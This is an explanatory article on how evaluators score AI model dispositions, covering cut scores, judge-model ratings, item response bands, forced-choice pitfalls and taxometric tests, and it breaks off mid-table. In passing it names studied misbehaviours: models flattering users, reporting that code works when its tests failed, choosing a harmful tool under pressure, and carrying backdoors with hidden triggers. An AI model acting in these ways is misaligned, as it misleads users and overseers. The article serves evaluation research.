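# Measuring AI dispositions as categories or as continuous scores, and the errors that cutting a scale creates

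## Categories, dimensions and cuts

Evaluations of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, measure either how well a model performs, such as whether it can repair a broken program, or how it tends to behave. Behaviour includes whether a model flatters its users, hides its mistakes or takes a forbidden shortcut under pressure, and evidence about it nearly always comes in degrees. A model may flatter a little in one conversation and a lot in the next, and more often than one competitor but less often than another. The people who read the results mostly want a category, such as safe or unsafe, aligned or misaligned, pass or fail. To produce one, somebody has to pick a point on a scale and give everything beyond it a different name.

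A cut, also called a threshold or cut score, is the point on a scale that separates two labels. Dichotomizing means using a cut to replace a graded score with one of those labels. Schools do this to exam marks, and doctors do it to blood pressure readings. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits, have about a century of experience with how this affects the data.

### Dispositions and capabilities

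A disposition is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation, while a capability is what it is able to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but, like much of the AI literature, uses "propensity" for disposition. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* treats "propensity" and "disposition" as synonyms.

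A model can have a capability without the disposition to use it. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* reproduces a definition from the evaluation group Apollo Research, which gives the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that could write discriminatory text but usually refused politely when asked. A disposition without the capability is harder to detect. A model that would break into a server if it could, but lacks the skill, leaves the server alone, so its record looks the same as that of a model that declined to try.

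*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving a model a task and two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful, that take the same skill to call. The model is told that both tools reach the same goal and is warned about the consequences of using the harmful one. The safe tool then keeps returning errors, while messages about deadlines or scarce resources put the model under pressure. Since skill doesn't favor either tool, the model's choice is evidence about its disposition.

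Dispositions are also harder to score than capabilities. CeSIA's *Dangerous Propensity Evaluations*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, observes that capability tests often have a clear criterion of success. A test of program repair, for example, can check whether the repaired program runs. There is no such criterion for when politeness becomes flattery. More capability generally helps, but Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that a model can have too much or too little of a disposition. A financial adviser, for instance, can lose a client's money by being reckless or fail to invest it by being extremely averse to risk.

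Philosophers usually describe a disposition by a stimulus condition and a manifestation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). A fragile glass, for example, breaks (the manifestation) when someone strikes it (the stimulus condition). Everyday words like "fragile" leave both unstated, and so do many of the words in AI policy. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose models, lists "misalignment with human values" among the propensities that may be sources of risk. To test for this, an evaluator has to turn it into a behaviour in a specific situation, such as "reports that the code works when its own tests have failed".

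Most people would call a glass fragile even if it were packed in foam and would survive a blow. This is a problem for defining fragility as being such that the glass would break if struck. A model behind a filter that blocks harmful output is in a similar position. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman therefore proposed that an object is disposed to do something when it would do it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, where context helps to determine what counts as suitable. One object is more disposed than another when it would do the thing in a greater proportion of cases. AI evaluators do something very similar in practice when they measure a rate and then put a cut in it to get a yes-or-no category.

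As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the proposal is difficult to apply because it is hard to make sense of a proportion of infinitely many possible cases, some of which ought to count for more than others. This difficulty also affects evaluators. They can always calculate a proportion from a finite list of scenarios, but the result depends on which scenarios they choose. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn that a single summary score is sensitive to the mixture of situations in the test. For example, if a model flatters people about their poems but never about their tax returns, its measured rate of flattery depends on the share of scenarios that involve poems.

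### One hundred scenarios

Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios to test whether a new model flatters its users. In one, a user presents a business plan with a serious arithmetic error and asks for an opinion. The figures below are invented for illustration.

The developer runs the model through each scenario once. Each complete run is called a rollout, and here it is a five-turn conversation with a simulated user. A judge model, a second language model given scoring instructions, scores each transcript from 1 (no flattery) to 10 (extreme flattery). The conversation about the business plan gets a 6 because the tested model praised the plan warmly and mentioned the error in its last sentence.

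The developer then counts every score of 7 or more as "behaviour present". *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to automatically generated tests. Twelve of the 100 rollouts qualify, not including the business plan, so the model's rate is 12%. This is an exceedance rate, the share of rollouts (or of single responses) whose score lies beyond a cut on the undesirable side.

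The developer then converts the rate into a grade. Its policy grades a rate under 5% as "low", 5% to 15% as "moderate", and anything above 15% as "high". This model's grade is moderate. The policy permits public release of models graded low or moderate, but not high, so the developer releases the model.

### Four places where a cut can enter

That story contains three cuts: one in the rollout scores, one in the model's rate and one in the decision. A fourth can come earlier, at the level of a single response.

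An evaluator can label each reply instead of scoring the whole conversation. Sehwag and colleagues do this when they record which of the two tools a model picked. A tool call is a discrete event, so detecting it doesn't require a cutoff on a scale. But the label doesn't show how close the choice was. One model might pick the harmful tool in 51 of 100 identical attempts and another in 99, yet both may get the same label if each has only one attempt. Repeating the attempt recovers much of this information. Labeling flattery loses more, because a reply with one compliment too many and a reply that conceals a fatal error both get the label "flattering", and repetition doesn't distinguish them.

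At the level of the rollout, the rule of 7 or more erases the difference between a 1 and a 6, and between a 7 and a 10. It keeps only the difference between a 6 and a 7, which may be the one the judge is least sure of. Two models with very different habits can come out the same:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the 100 rollouts | 88 score 1, 12 score 10 | 88 score 6, 12 score 7 |
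| Rate with the cut at 7 | 12% | 12% |
| Rate with the cut at 6 | 12% | 100% |
| Average score | 2.08 | 6.12 |

Model A is usually honest but occasionally goes badly wrong, while Model B exaggerates slightly in every conversation. Someone might reasonably prefer either, depending on what the model is for, but nobody can choose between them from the 12% figure.

This is why a rate needs some care. It is a number between 0 and 1, it can take many values, and it looks like a continuous measurement of the model. As a description of the model it is graded. But each rollout entered it as a yes or a no, so it rests on a cut one level down. Written out, with c for the cut:

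R(c) = (number of rollouts scoring c or more) / (number of rollouts)

The published rate, R(7), is one point on a curve. Publishing R at every cut from 2 to 10 would give the whole distribution of scores. It would also give the average score, which equals R(1) + R(2) + … + R(10). The average is 1 + 9 × 0.12 = 2.08 for Model A and 6 + 0.12 = 6.12 for Model B. Reporting a percentage instead of a verdict therefore removes the cut applied to the model but keeps the cut applied to each rollout.

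At the level of the model, the cut turns the rate into a grade, as in the AILuminate safety benchmark. Under the invented policy, rates of 6% and 14% get the same grade, while 15% and 16% get different ones, even though with 100 scenarios they differ by a single conversation. The rate also doesn't show which scenarios went wrong. All twelve bad rollouts might have been about health, for example. Averaging removes that information whether or not the rate is then cut into grades.

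The release decision also merges grades, since models rated low and moderate are both released. The AI Office asks developers for a similar structure, in which they define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities and, optionally, its propensities. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. Developers proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, and they must include a safety margin to account for the limits of their tests. The margin restores some of the information lost in the cut, because it gives a narrow pass less weight than a comfortable one.

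### What lies behind the scores

An evaluator can observe the judge's scores, the rate and the grade, but not the disposition itself. Psychometricians use the term latent variable for an unobserved trait that observed scores reflect. Intelligence, as distinct from answers on an intelligence test, is the familiar example. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat a model's aversion to risk as a latent variable. They place it on a continuous scale, and its position makes some answers more probable than others, although they record each answer only as a success or a failure.

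A latent variable may be a dimension, on which cases differ by degree, or a taxon, a real, non-arbitrary type that a case either belongs to or does not. Height, though not latent, is a dimension, because there is no gap between tall people and short people. Pregnancy is a taxon. An evaluator can't tell which kind of variable they are measuring from the form of the data alone. Yes-or-no answers can come from a continuous trait, as they do in the model of risk aversion, and graded readings can come from a taxon, as when a laboratory measures the concentration of a pregnancy hormone in the blood. Telling them apart takes a separate investigation, and the psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed a family of statistical procedures for it, called taxometric analysis. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) describes taxometric analysis as a search for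 discontinuities in how several indicators of a trait relate to one another.

Any measurement of a trait contains error, whether the trait is categorical or continuous. Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and researchers usually express it as a correlation. Suppose the developer tests ten models on Monday and again on Tuesday with fresh scenarios. The test is reliable if the models with high rates on Monday also have high rates on Tuesday. (Having the judge score Monday's transcripts a second time would check only the judge.) For labels, the corresponding measure is classification consistency, the probability that two independent measurements give the same label. A model whose long-run rate is close to 15% might come out at 13% on Monday and 17% on Tuesday. The two rates are close, but the label changes from moderate to high, and the developer would have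 held the model back on Tuesday.

### Three separate questions

Disputes over a label like "misaligned" tend to confuse three questions: whether the disposition comes in types, how much information is lost by cutting a scale, and whether anyone needs a yes-or-no answer.

Whether types exist is a factual question about the latent variable, and the answer affects where a cut should go. One example is emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on narrow harmful data. Such a model may have become a different kind of model, or it may have moved along a scale on which every model has a place. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, a study of young people who show little guilt or empathy, describes how to choose a cut in each case. If real groups exist, the task is to find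 the value that best separates them. If the trait is continuous, no such value exists, and the cut needs a justification from outside the trait, such as the harm that tends to follow above a certain level.

The amount of useful information a cut discards can be calculated, and it depends on where the cases lie and what the reader wants to do with the result. Suppose a buyer wants to avoid models that flatter. If every model had a flattery rate either under 2% or over 60%, a cut at 15% would discard almost nothing the buyer needs, even if the underlying trait were continuous. The same cut would discard much more of what the buyer needs if most models lay between 10% and 20%. A cut can lose useful information even when it separates real categories. A home pregnancy test cuts a hormone level to detect a real category, but it discards anything a doctor could have learned from the level about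 how the pregnancy is going.

Whether we need a yes-or-no answer depends on the decision we have to make. Blood pressure varies continuously, with no gap between healthy people and people with hypertension, but a doctor must decide whether to prescribe medication. Driving skill also varies continuously, but an examiner must decide whether to grant a licence. The pass mark can be reasonable even though some people who fail drive almost as well as some who pass. Toffalini and colleagues take this view of diagnoses such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. If the underlying traits are continuous, a diagnosis may still help people get services or support at school, but it is not evidence of a natural break between those who have the disorder and those who don't.

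Even where the types are real, researchers may not need to pass or fail models. Some models carry a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on a behaviour the model otherwise never shows. A given backdoor is either present or absent, but a researcher studying how training introduces backdoors may have no pass-or-fail decision to make. Likewise, a team that tracks flattery across training stages can plot the average score without cutting the scale.

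A decision that needs categories may need more than two. Under the AI Office's code, a developer who finds a risk unacceptable can restrict who may use the model, add safeguards and assess it again, or keep it off the market. A "fail" result alone isn't enough for the developer to choose among these actions.

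## Scoring a disposition on a scale

The first step is to record what the model did, and no later calculation can restore what the record leaves out. Six recording formats are common. The table applies them to the conversation about the business plan with the arithmetic error, starting with the format that records the least information. The entries are made up.

| Format | Who produces the record | Record |
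|---|---|---|
| Forced binary choice | The tested model, picking one of two written replies | B, the flattering reply |
| Yes-or-no judgement | A judge | No flattery |
| Short ordinal scale | A judge | 3 out of 5 |
| 0 to 100 rating | A judge | 58 |
| Probability-weighted score | A judge, through its probabilities for each score | 5.9 out of 10 |
| Response probabilities | The tested model, through its probabilities for each reply | 0.64 for B, 0.36 for A |

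### Six ways to record a reply

A forced binary choice is easy to score because the answer is a single letter, which needs no judge model to interpret. However, like the choice between two tools, it doesn't show how strongly the model leaned toward its answer. It also doesn't show what the model would have written if it could answer freely.

With a yes-or-no judgement, the model replies in its own words and a judge labels the reply. People can check these labels quickly, but the labels hide a cutoff, because the judge has to decide how much praise counts as flattery, and two judges may set that point differently. *UQLM* (2025), which describes a software package for estimating how uncertain language models are, also offers a three-level version, in which a judge scores an answer 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for uncertain and 1 for correct. An evaluator who copied this for flattery would have to say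 whether 0.5 means mild flattery or a reply the judge can't assess.

A short ordinal scale, typically with five or ten points, can record mild cases, and the evaluator can describe every point in words, but judges leave much of the scale unused. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judge models rated single responses from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10, and the scores bunched near the top. On the five-point scale, ties were frequent, and the response that GPT-4 preferred got the strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs when Llama 70B was the judge and in only 16.9% when InternLM2.5 20B was.

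A 0 to 100 scale offers more possible scores but doesn't stop them from clustering. *Taming Variability* (2025) describes a judge that rates short answers from 0 to 100 with one decimal place, which allows 1,001 scores. The prompt includes three worked examples, one low, one middling and one high, to keep the scores from clustering. Describing every possible score is impractical, so the judge has to infer what a score such as 58 means from the examples.

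A probability-weighted score uses information that the printed number discards. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a judge about to print a score has a probability for each score. If these are 0.3 for a 5, 0.5 for a 6 and 0.2 for a 7, the score usually recorded is 6, while the weighted score is 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.9. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that this mean consistently outperforms the single most likely score. The advantage shrinks when the judge reasons in writing first, because the reasoning often puts nearly all the probability on one number. On RewardBench, a test of whether judges prefer the better of two responses, dropping the written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points when using the mean and 1.4 when using the most likely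 score.

An evaluator can also read the probabilities that the tested model assigns to its possible replies, which gives in one reading what would otherwise take many repeated attempts. But a model can flatter in many different wordings, so the evaluator has to add up the probabilities of all the replies that mean the same thing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example. Under one prompt, a model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". Under a reworded prompt with the same information, it assigns 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely of the two phrases changes, but the total probability of an urgent reply stays at 0.60.

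Dixon studies uncertainty about the world, where such a total still has to be calibrated against the facts. An evaluator of dispositions doesn't need that calibration, because the probability of a flattering reply is the tendency being measured. Dixon also found that these probabilities were more informative than the ones a model wrote when asked, although they still depended on the order of the evidence. The method requires a provider that reveals the probabilities, and it doesn't work for long conversations, because nobody can list the possible replies.

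### The band in which a response succeeds

A single forced choice retains little information, but an evaluator can combine many of them into a graded estimate. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do this by adapting item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that infers a person's ability from the questions they get right. In that theory, more ability always makes success more likely. The probability of success on an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability, b is the item's difficulty and a sets how steeply the probability rises with ability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape and equals 1/2 at x = 0, so a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time.

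Dispositions don't follow this pattern. Suppose a model can take $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10. On a scale of risk aversion where 0 is neutral, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put the range that leads to the right choice at −3 to +1. Every item has such a band, with a lower edge l and an upper edge u, and the probability of success forms a hill over it:

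P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

The first logistic factor drops when the model has too little of the disposition, and the second drops when it has too much. The terms a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)² correct the curve's shape, where r is half the width of the band.

Without these corrections, the probability of success for a narrow band would peak well below 1, as if no model could reliably succeed on a delicate item. When a model chooses between a red pot holding $100 and a blue pot holding more, a slight liking for red is enough to cause a mistake if the blue pot holds $101, but it takes a strong liking if the blue pot holds $200. A model that prefers blue should succeed every time in both cases. With the corrections, P is exactly 1 at the centre of the band and about 0.5 at its edges. For the gamble above, with a = 1, the probability of success is 1 for a model at −1, 0.90 at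 0, 0.54 at +1 and 0.17 at +2. If the upper edge moves to infinity, the formula becomes the one for abilities.

The midpoint alone can't replace the two edges. The midpoint is 0 both for an item where any level is acceptable and for an item where only perfect neutrality is acceptable.

GPT-4.1 sets the bands, using a rubric that describes the levels from −3 to +3. It works down from 0, judging at each level whether a model with that score would still pick the right option more than half the time, and stops when the answer is no. Then it works up from 0 in the same way.

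The evaluator next gives the tested model several hundred items and records each result as y = 1 for success or y = 0 for failure. Any candidate level θ implies a probability p of success on each item. The estimate is the θ that makes the actual results most probable, which means the one that maximises the sum, over all items, of

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

A computer finds the model's level by numerical search. Roughly speaking, a model that succeeds when the upper edge is +2 and fails when it is 0 gets a score near +1. In a simulation with a true level of −1.5, this method gave −1.51. A cruder method, which picks the level whose surrounding bands have the highest success rate, gave −1.09.

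### How well the estimates matched the prompted levels

To test the method, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted twelve models to show each of the seven levels on four dispositions: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. For +2 on risk aversion, for example, they told the model to choose the safe option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than 200% of its expected value.

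The correlation between prompted and estimated levels was at least 0.90 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and disposition. The results were weakest for introversion, where only four of the twelve models reached 0.90 and one version of NVIDIA's Nemotron had a correlation of 0.12.

A high correlation shows that the estimates rise with the prompts, but they can do that and still be far from the intended levels:

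| Prompted level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, red over blue | −2.80 | −1.39 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 2.83 |
| Ministral 3, ultracrepidarianism | −1.61 | −1.24 | −0.60 | −0.58 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 1.07 |

Ministral has a higher correlation than Llama (0.99 against 0.96), but its estimates miss the prompted level by 1.0 on average, twice as much as Llama's. Llama's estimates hardly differ across the three middle prompts. Occasionally the answers barely constrained the estimate. When OpenAI's o1 was prompted to −3 on ultracrepidarianism, the estimate was −13.68 with a standard error of 393.

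It's hard to tell whether these errors come from the model or from the method, because a model prompted to behave at +3 may not fully follow the instruction. The results therefore support statements such as "this model is more risk-averse than it was last month" better than "this model is at +2".

Another test is whether the bands help to predict behaviour on other tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of 360 questions a model would get right, half of them unanswerable from the text provided. They scored it by the probability that it ranked a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. Given only the abilities each question required, the classifier averaged about 0.68. Adding the bands for ultracrepidarianism produced a small gain of almost 0.02. On six existing benchmarks not designed around these dispositions, the gain was also small,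 at 0.019 when the classifier had to predict results on a benchmark absent from its training data and close to zero otherwise.

### A battery of 28 dispositions

Romero and colleagues have since extended the approach from four dispositions to 28. These include risk aversion and impatience, needs such as the need for power, the "Big Five" personality traits, social strategies such as cooperativeness and Machiavellianism, and ten basic human values. Each has a rubric with seven levels. At −1 on cooperativeness, an agent gives up small gains in efficiency to avoid working with others. At −2, it collaborates only when the stakes are extreme, and at −3 it doesn't collaborate even then.

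The battery contains 8,376 forced-choice items written by GPT-4o. Each offers a correct option, an option that expresses the bias, and a distractor that is wrong for an unrelated reason. Each item separates two neighbouring levels. For example, an item that separates −3 from −2 has the band −2 to +3, because every model at −2 or above should answer it correctly. Every band extends to one end of the scale, so a single item can detect too much of a disposition or too little, but not both.

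To check the bands, Romero and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate every item without seeing the intended band. It reproduced both edges of the band exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level on both for 83.2%. Agreement was worst for bands that stopped at 0, with exact matches on fewer than 9% of those items. These items separate a neutral model from a mildly biased one, and many evaluators would want to put a cut there.

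Both models worked from the same rubrics, so the comparison tests consistency, not correctness. Romero and colleagues say no ground truth exists for the right band, and they haven't yet used the battery to estimate any model's level.

### What a forced choice hides

A model that ignores the content of questions with correct answers will get many of them wrong, but value dilemmas have no correct answers to provide this check. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas in which either option was defensible, 40 times each, and asked for a single letter. They swapped the labels in half of the attempts, a standard precaution called counterbalancing, because models may favour a letter regardless of its meaning. They calculated how decided each model was by averaging 2 × |P − 0.5| over the dilemmas, where P is the share of attempts in which the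 model chose a given option. The index is 1 for a model that always picks the same side of each dilemma and 0 for one that splits evenly on every dilemma.

On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 attempts, and again in all 20 with the labels swapped. It had therefore chosen each option half the time, so the index counted it as perfectly neutral. Won and colleagues call this position lock. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas and scored 0.06 on the index, while Opus was locked on 11 and scored 0.34. A truly indifferent model would appear locked on about six by chance, so the nine recorded for Claude Sonnet 5 are not clear evidence of position lock.

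The scores also depended on how the researchers accessed and ran the models. When they switched Opus from Anthropic's command-line program to its API, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.66. DeepSeek's rose from 0.06 to 0.63 once they gave it room to reason. Won and colleagues conclude that the low scores measured a habit with letters, but they don't regard the higher ones as the models' true values.

A forced choice can also hide a refusal. Opus declined to answer in 74 of 720 attempts through the direct interface, objecting, for example, that one letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation, but it never declined through the command-line program. The researchers' software at first extracted letters from Claude Haiku 4.5 replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", and so recorded choices the model had refused to make.

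When Won and colleagues repeated the original Korean dilemmas in English with the eight models that weren't fully locked, P moved by about 0.20 on average, and each model changed sides on two to six of the 18 dilemmas. A label such as "puts colleagues before deadlines" could therefore be true of a model in Korean but not in English.

Some of these problems can be fixed. Won and colleagues recommend noting the most frequent letter under each labelling, reporting the share of locked dilemmas alongside the index, and comparing that share with chance. Where many dilemmas are locked, they suggest calculating the index separately for the rest. Opus scored 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where it responded to the content. Clear disagreements between models still hold, because a locked model scores 0.5 and so can't fall firmly on the opposite side from another model.

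### When the behaviour itself has a step

A yes-or-no record can mix up two tendencies even when the model attends to the content. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separate them using signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides whether a signal is present. Sensitivity is how well a model distinguishes situations that warrant action from those that don't. The criterion is how much evidence it needs before it acts. Let H be the share of warranted cases in which the model acts and F the share of unwarranted cases in which it acts. Then

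sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Suppose one model acts in 80% of warranted and 40% of unwarranted cases, and another in 60% and 20%. If the two kinds of case are equally common, both models are right 70% of the time, and both have a d′ of 1.09. But the first has a criterion of −0.29 and acts too readily, while the other has +0.29 and holds back too much. Their identical accuracy conceals opposite faults.

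To compare criteria across models, Dong and colleagues wrote 1,880 questions about physical situations, such as whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room. A fixed rule scores the evidence for acting by how much closer the tool brings the room to normal. If the room is 2 units too dry and the humidifier adds 2, the score is +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes 3 would leave the room 5 units too dry, so it scores 2 − 5 = −3. The right answer is yes if the score is above 0. Many questions come in pairs that put the same tool in two situations with opposite answers, so a model can't answer both correctly just by knowing what the tool does.

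They put these questions to 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers. The slope of the curve measures sensitivity, and the evidence score at which it crosses one half is the criterion. For the 21 models that answered without written reasoning and had a well-determined criterion, the median share of yes answers was:

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
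|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of yes answers | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The models respond to the sign of the evidence but not to its size. The jump in yes answers between −1 and 0 was statistically significant in 19 of the 21 models, and none said yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. The jump comes just below the rule's boundary because every question with a score of 0 involves a tool that overshoots slightly, and models accept these tools about as often as helpful ones. The models could judge size only from words like "slightly" and "dangerously" and from general knowledge of the tool, so they may have failed to work it out rather than disregarded it.

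In this case the behaviour is step-like, so recording only whether the evidence favoured action loses very little information. A simple step predicted new answers about as well as the smooth curve. But the step describes how each model reacts to evidence and doesn't sort the models into two kinds. Their rates of saying yes to helpful actions ranged from 0.30 to 0.76.

Eighteen of the 21 models were conservative, meaning that they answered yes less often than the rule warranted. For a few, the cause was a bias toward the word "no", similar to the bias toward a letter in the value dilemmas. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models with reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered no to both the original and reversed questions. The other twelve remained conservative after a correction for this bias.

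The criterion also seems to depend on the type of situation. Across 18 models, the criterion on this test correlated at −0.01 with the criterion on When2Call, a test of when to use software tools, whereas sensitivity on the two tests correlated at 0.67. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that is cautious about humidifiers will also be cautious about running code.

Two models may both approve the humidifier in the dry room and in the wet one, yet differ in a way that only their response probabilities would reveal. A model that ignores the state of the room has about the same probability of saying yes in both rooms, while one that is merely permissive has a higher probability in the dry room.

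### The ordinal-scale objection

A judge's 1 to 10 score is arguably only ordinal. A 7 is worse than a 6, but the step from 6 to 7 may not equal the step from 2 to 3, and averages depend on those distances. Suppose one model scores 5 in every rollout, and another scores 2 in half of them and 7 in the rest. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so the steady model looks worse. If the replies scored 7 are harmful enough to be scored 10 instead, the second average becomes 6 and the order of the models reverses, although the ranking of the replies hasn't changed.

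An exceedance rate doesn't have this weakness. The share of rollouts at or beyond the point that the rubric describes as 7 stays the same whatever number the evaluator assigns to that point. This is a reason to count rollouts instead of averaging their scores, but not to use a single cut, because renumbering doesn't change the rates at the other cuts either.

Cutting a scale into categories doesn't remove false precision either. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that judges often change their score when they rate the same response again. If a judge can't reliably tell a 6 from a 7, a cut at 7 turns that one-point difference into a disagreement about whether the behaviour occurred.

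Ordinal regression addresses the unequal steps directly. It assumes a continuous quantity behind the score and estimates the boundaries at which the judge moves from one number to the next. In the most common version,

P(score ≤ k) = σ(t_k − η)

where η is the position of the reply on the hidden scale and t_k is the boundary between the scores k and k + 1. The boundaries don't have to be evenly spaced. The distances that come out still depend on an assumption about the shape of the judge's errors, here a logistic one. The model also can't separate replies that the judge always ties, or show how much more harm a 7 does than a 6.

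Anchored rubrics, which attach descriptions and examples to the points on a scale, help judges mean the same thing by a 6. They don't make the steps between points equal, and the agreement they produce is limited. GPT-5.1 had detailed rubrics with examples when it rated the battery's items, but in more than two thirds of cases it still differed from the intended band by at least one level on at least one edge.

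A judge's full score distribution preserves distinctions that a single score loses. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues formally that two different assessments can have the same most likely score but different means. For example, a judge might give one reply a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both would usually be recorded as a 6, but their means are 7.2 and 4.8. However, taking the mean again assumes that the steps between scores are equal, and it gives a certain 6 the same result as an even split between 3 and 9. Publishing the probability of every score avoids both problems, but these probabilities describe only the judge's uncertainty. A judge that consistently mistakes warmth for flattery will produce a narrow distribution around the wrong score, and detecting that error requires a comparison with human ratings.

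## Testing whether a disposition comes in types

Even a good score doesn't show whether the models at the top of a scale are a different kind of model or just have more of the same trait. Plotting the scores and looking for two humps is an unreliable way to tell. Two equally common types with bell-shaped scores of equal spread produce a single hump if their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart. A continuous trait can produce two humps if all the scenarios are about equally likely to elicit the behavior, because most models may then show it nearly every time or hardly ever.

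Meehl suspected that people vulnerable to schizophrenia were a distinct type, and he tested this by looking at several measurements together. He and his colleagues described the method in a series of technical reports starting in the 1960s.

### Indicators that go together only in a mixture

An indicator is any measurement that reflects the trait in question. In a mixed group of dogs and cats, barking and fetching sticks are correlated, because dogs tend to do both and cats neither. Among dogs alone, most of that correlation disappears, because the dogs that bark most aren't especially keen on sticks. Arm length and leg length, however, both reflect body size, which is a dimension, and they are correlated among short people as well as among tall people.

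Covariance measures how far two indicators rise and fall together. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies each case's distance from the average on one indicator by its distance from the average on the other, and then averages the products. Suppose a share p of a group belongs to a taxon, whose members differ from everyone else by D₁ points on one indicator and D₂ on the other. If the indicators are unrelated within each type, then

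covariance = p(1 − p) × D₁ × D₂

The result is zero when the group contains only one type (p = 0 or p = 1) and highest when the two types are equally common (p = 0.5).

MAXCOV, short for "maximum covariance", looks for this peak. It needs three indicators. The analyst sorts the cases by one of them, divides the sorted list into windows, and calculates the covariance of the other two indicators in each window.

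Suppose an evaluator has 500 models and three indicators of flattery, each scored from 1 to 10: praise for weak business plans, agreement with false claims, and silence about users' mistakes. Suppose also that there are two types. Flatterers average 6 on the second and third indicators, and the other models average 2. After sorting by praise, the evaluator might get these five windows of 100 models (all the numbers are invented):

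| Window, by praise score | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterers among the 100 models | 0 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| Covariance if there are two types | 0 | 1.44 | 4.00 | 1.44 | 0 |
| Covariance if flattery is a dimension | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the middle window, the average on both indicators is 4. Flatterers score 2 above average on both indicators and the others score 2 below, so every product is 4. In the second window, the average is 2.4. The ten flatterers score 3.6 above it, for a product of 12.96, and the other ninety score 0.4 below it, for a product of 0.16. The average of the 100 products is 1.44. Real scores would vary within each type, but this wouldn't change the expected covariance as long as the variation within each type was unrelated between the two indicators.

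If flattery is a dimension, there are no types to mix. Models with similar praise scores still differ somewhat in how much they flatter, but these differences are about the same size in every window, so the curve is roughly flat.

### MAXEIG, MAMBAC and L-Mode

With more than three indicators, MAXCOV has to take them three at a time. A variant, MAXEIG ("maximum eigenvalue"), sorts cases by one indicator and uses all the others together. In each window, it finds the largest eigenvalue of the other indicators' covariance matrix, a single number for how strongly they vary together. The windows usually overlap by 90%, which makes the curve smoother. As with MAXCOV, a taxon gives a peak and a dimension gives a flat line. Ruscio and Wang advise against using the two methods to check each other, because their results are nearly identical.

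MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut") needs only two indicators. The analyst sorts the cases by one indicator, makes a cut near the bottom of the list, and subtracts the other indicator's average below the cut from its average above the cut. The analyst then moves the cut up and repeats the calculation. Ruscio and Wang's software makes 50 cuts by default, with the first and last each 25 cases from an end of the list.

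If there are two types, the difference between cases above and below the cut peaks near the cut that best separates the types, because any other cut puts more members of one type on the wrong side. If the trait is a dimension, the curve is bowl-shaped, because a cut near either end compares a few extreme cases with everyone else. This gives a larger difference than a cut in the middle, which compares two broad halves.

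L-Mode ("latent mode") combines three or more indicators into a single score for each case, without any sorting or cutting. It does this with factor analysis, which finds the common source of variation behind several indicators. The analyst then plots the distribution of the scores, expecting two humps for a taxon and one for a dimension. This is the same as the histogram check, except that the combined score contains less noise than any single indicator, so overlapping groups are easier to see.

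| Procedure | What the analyst plots | Curve for a taxon | Curve for a dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
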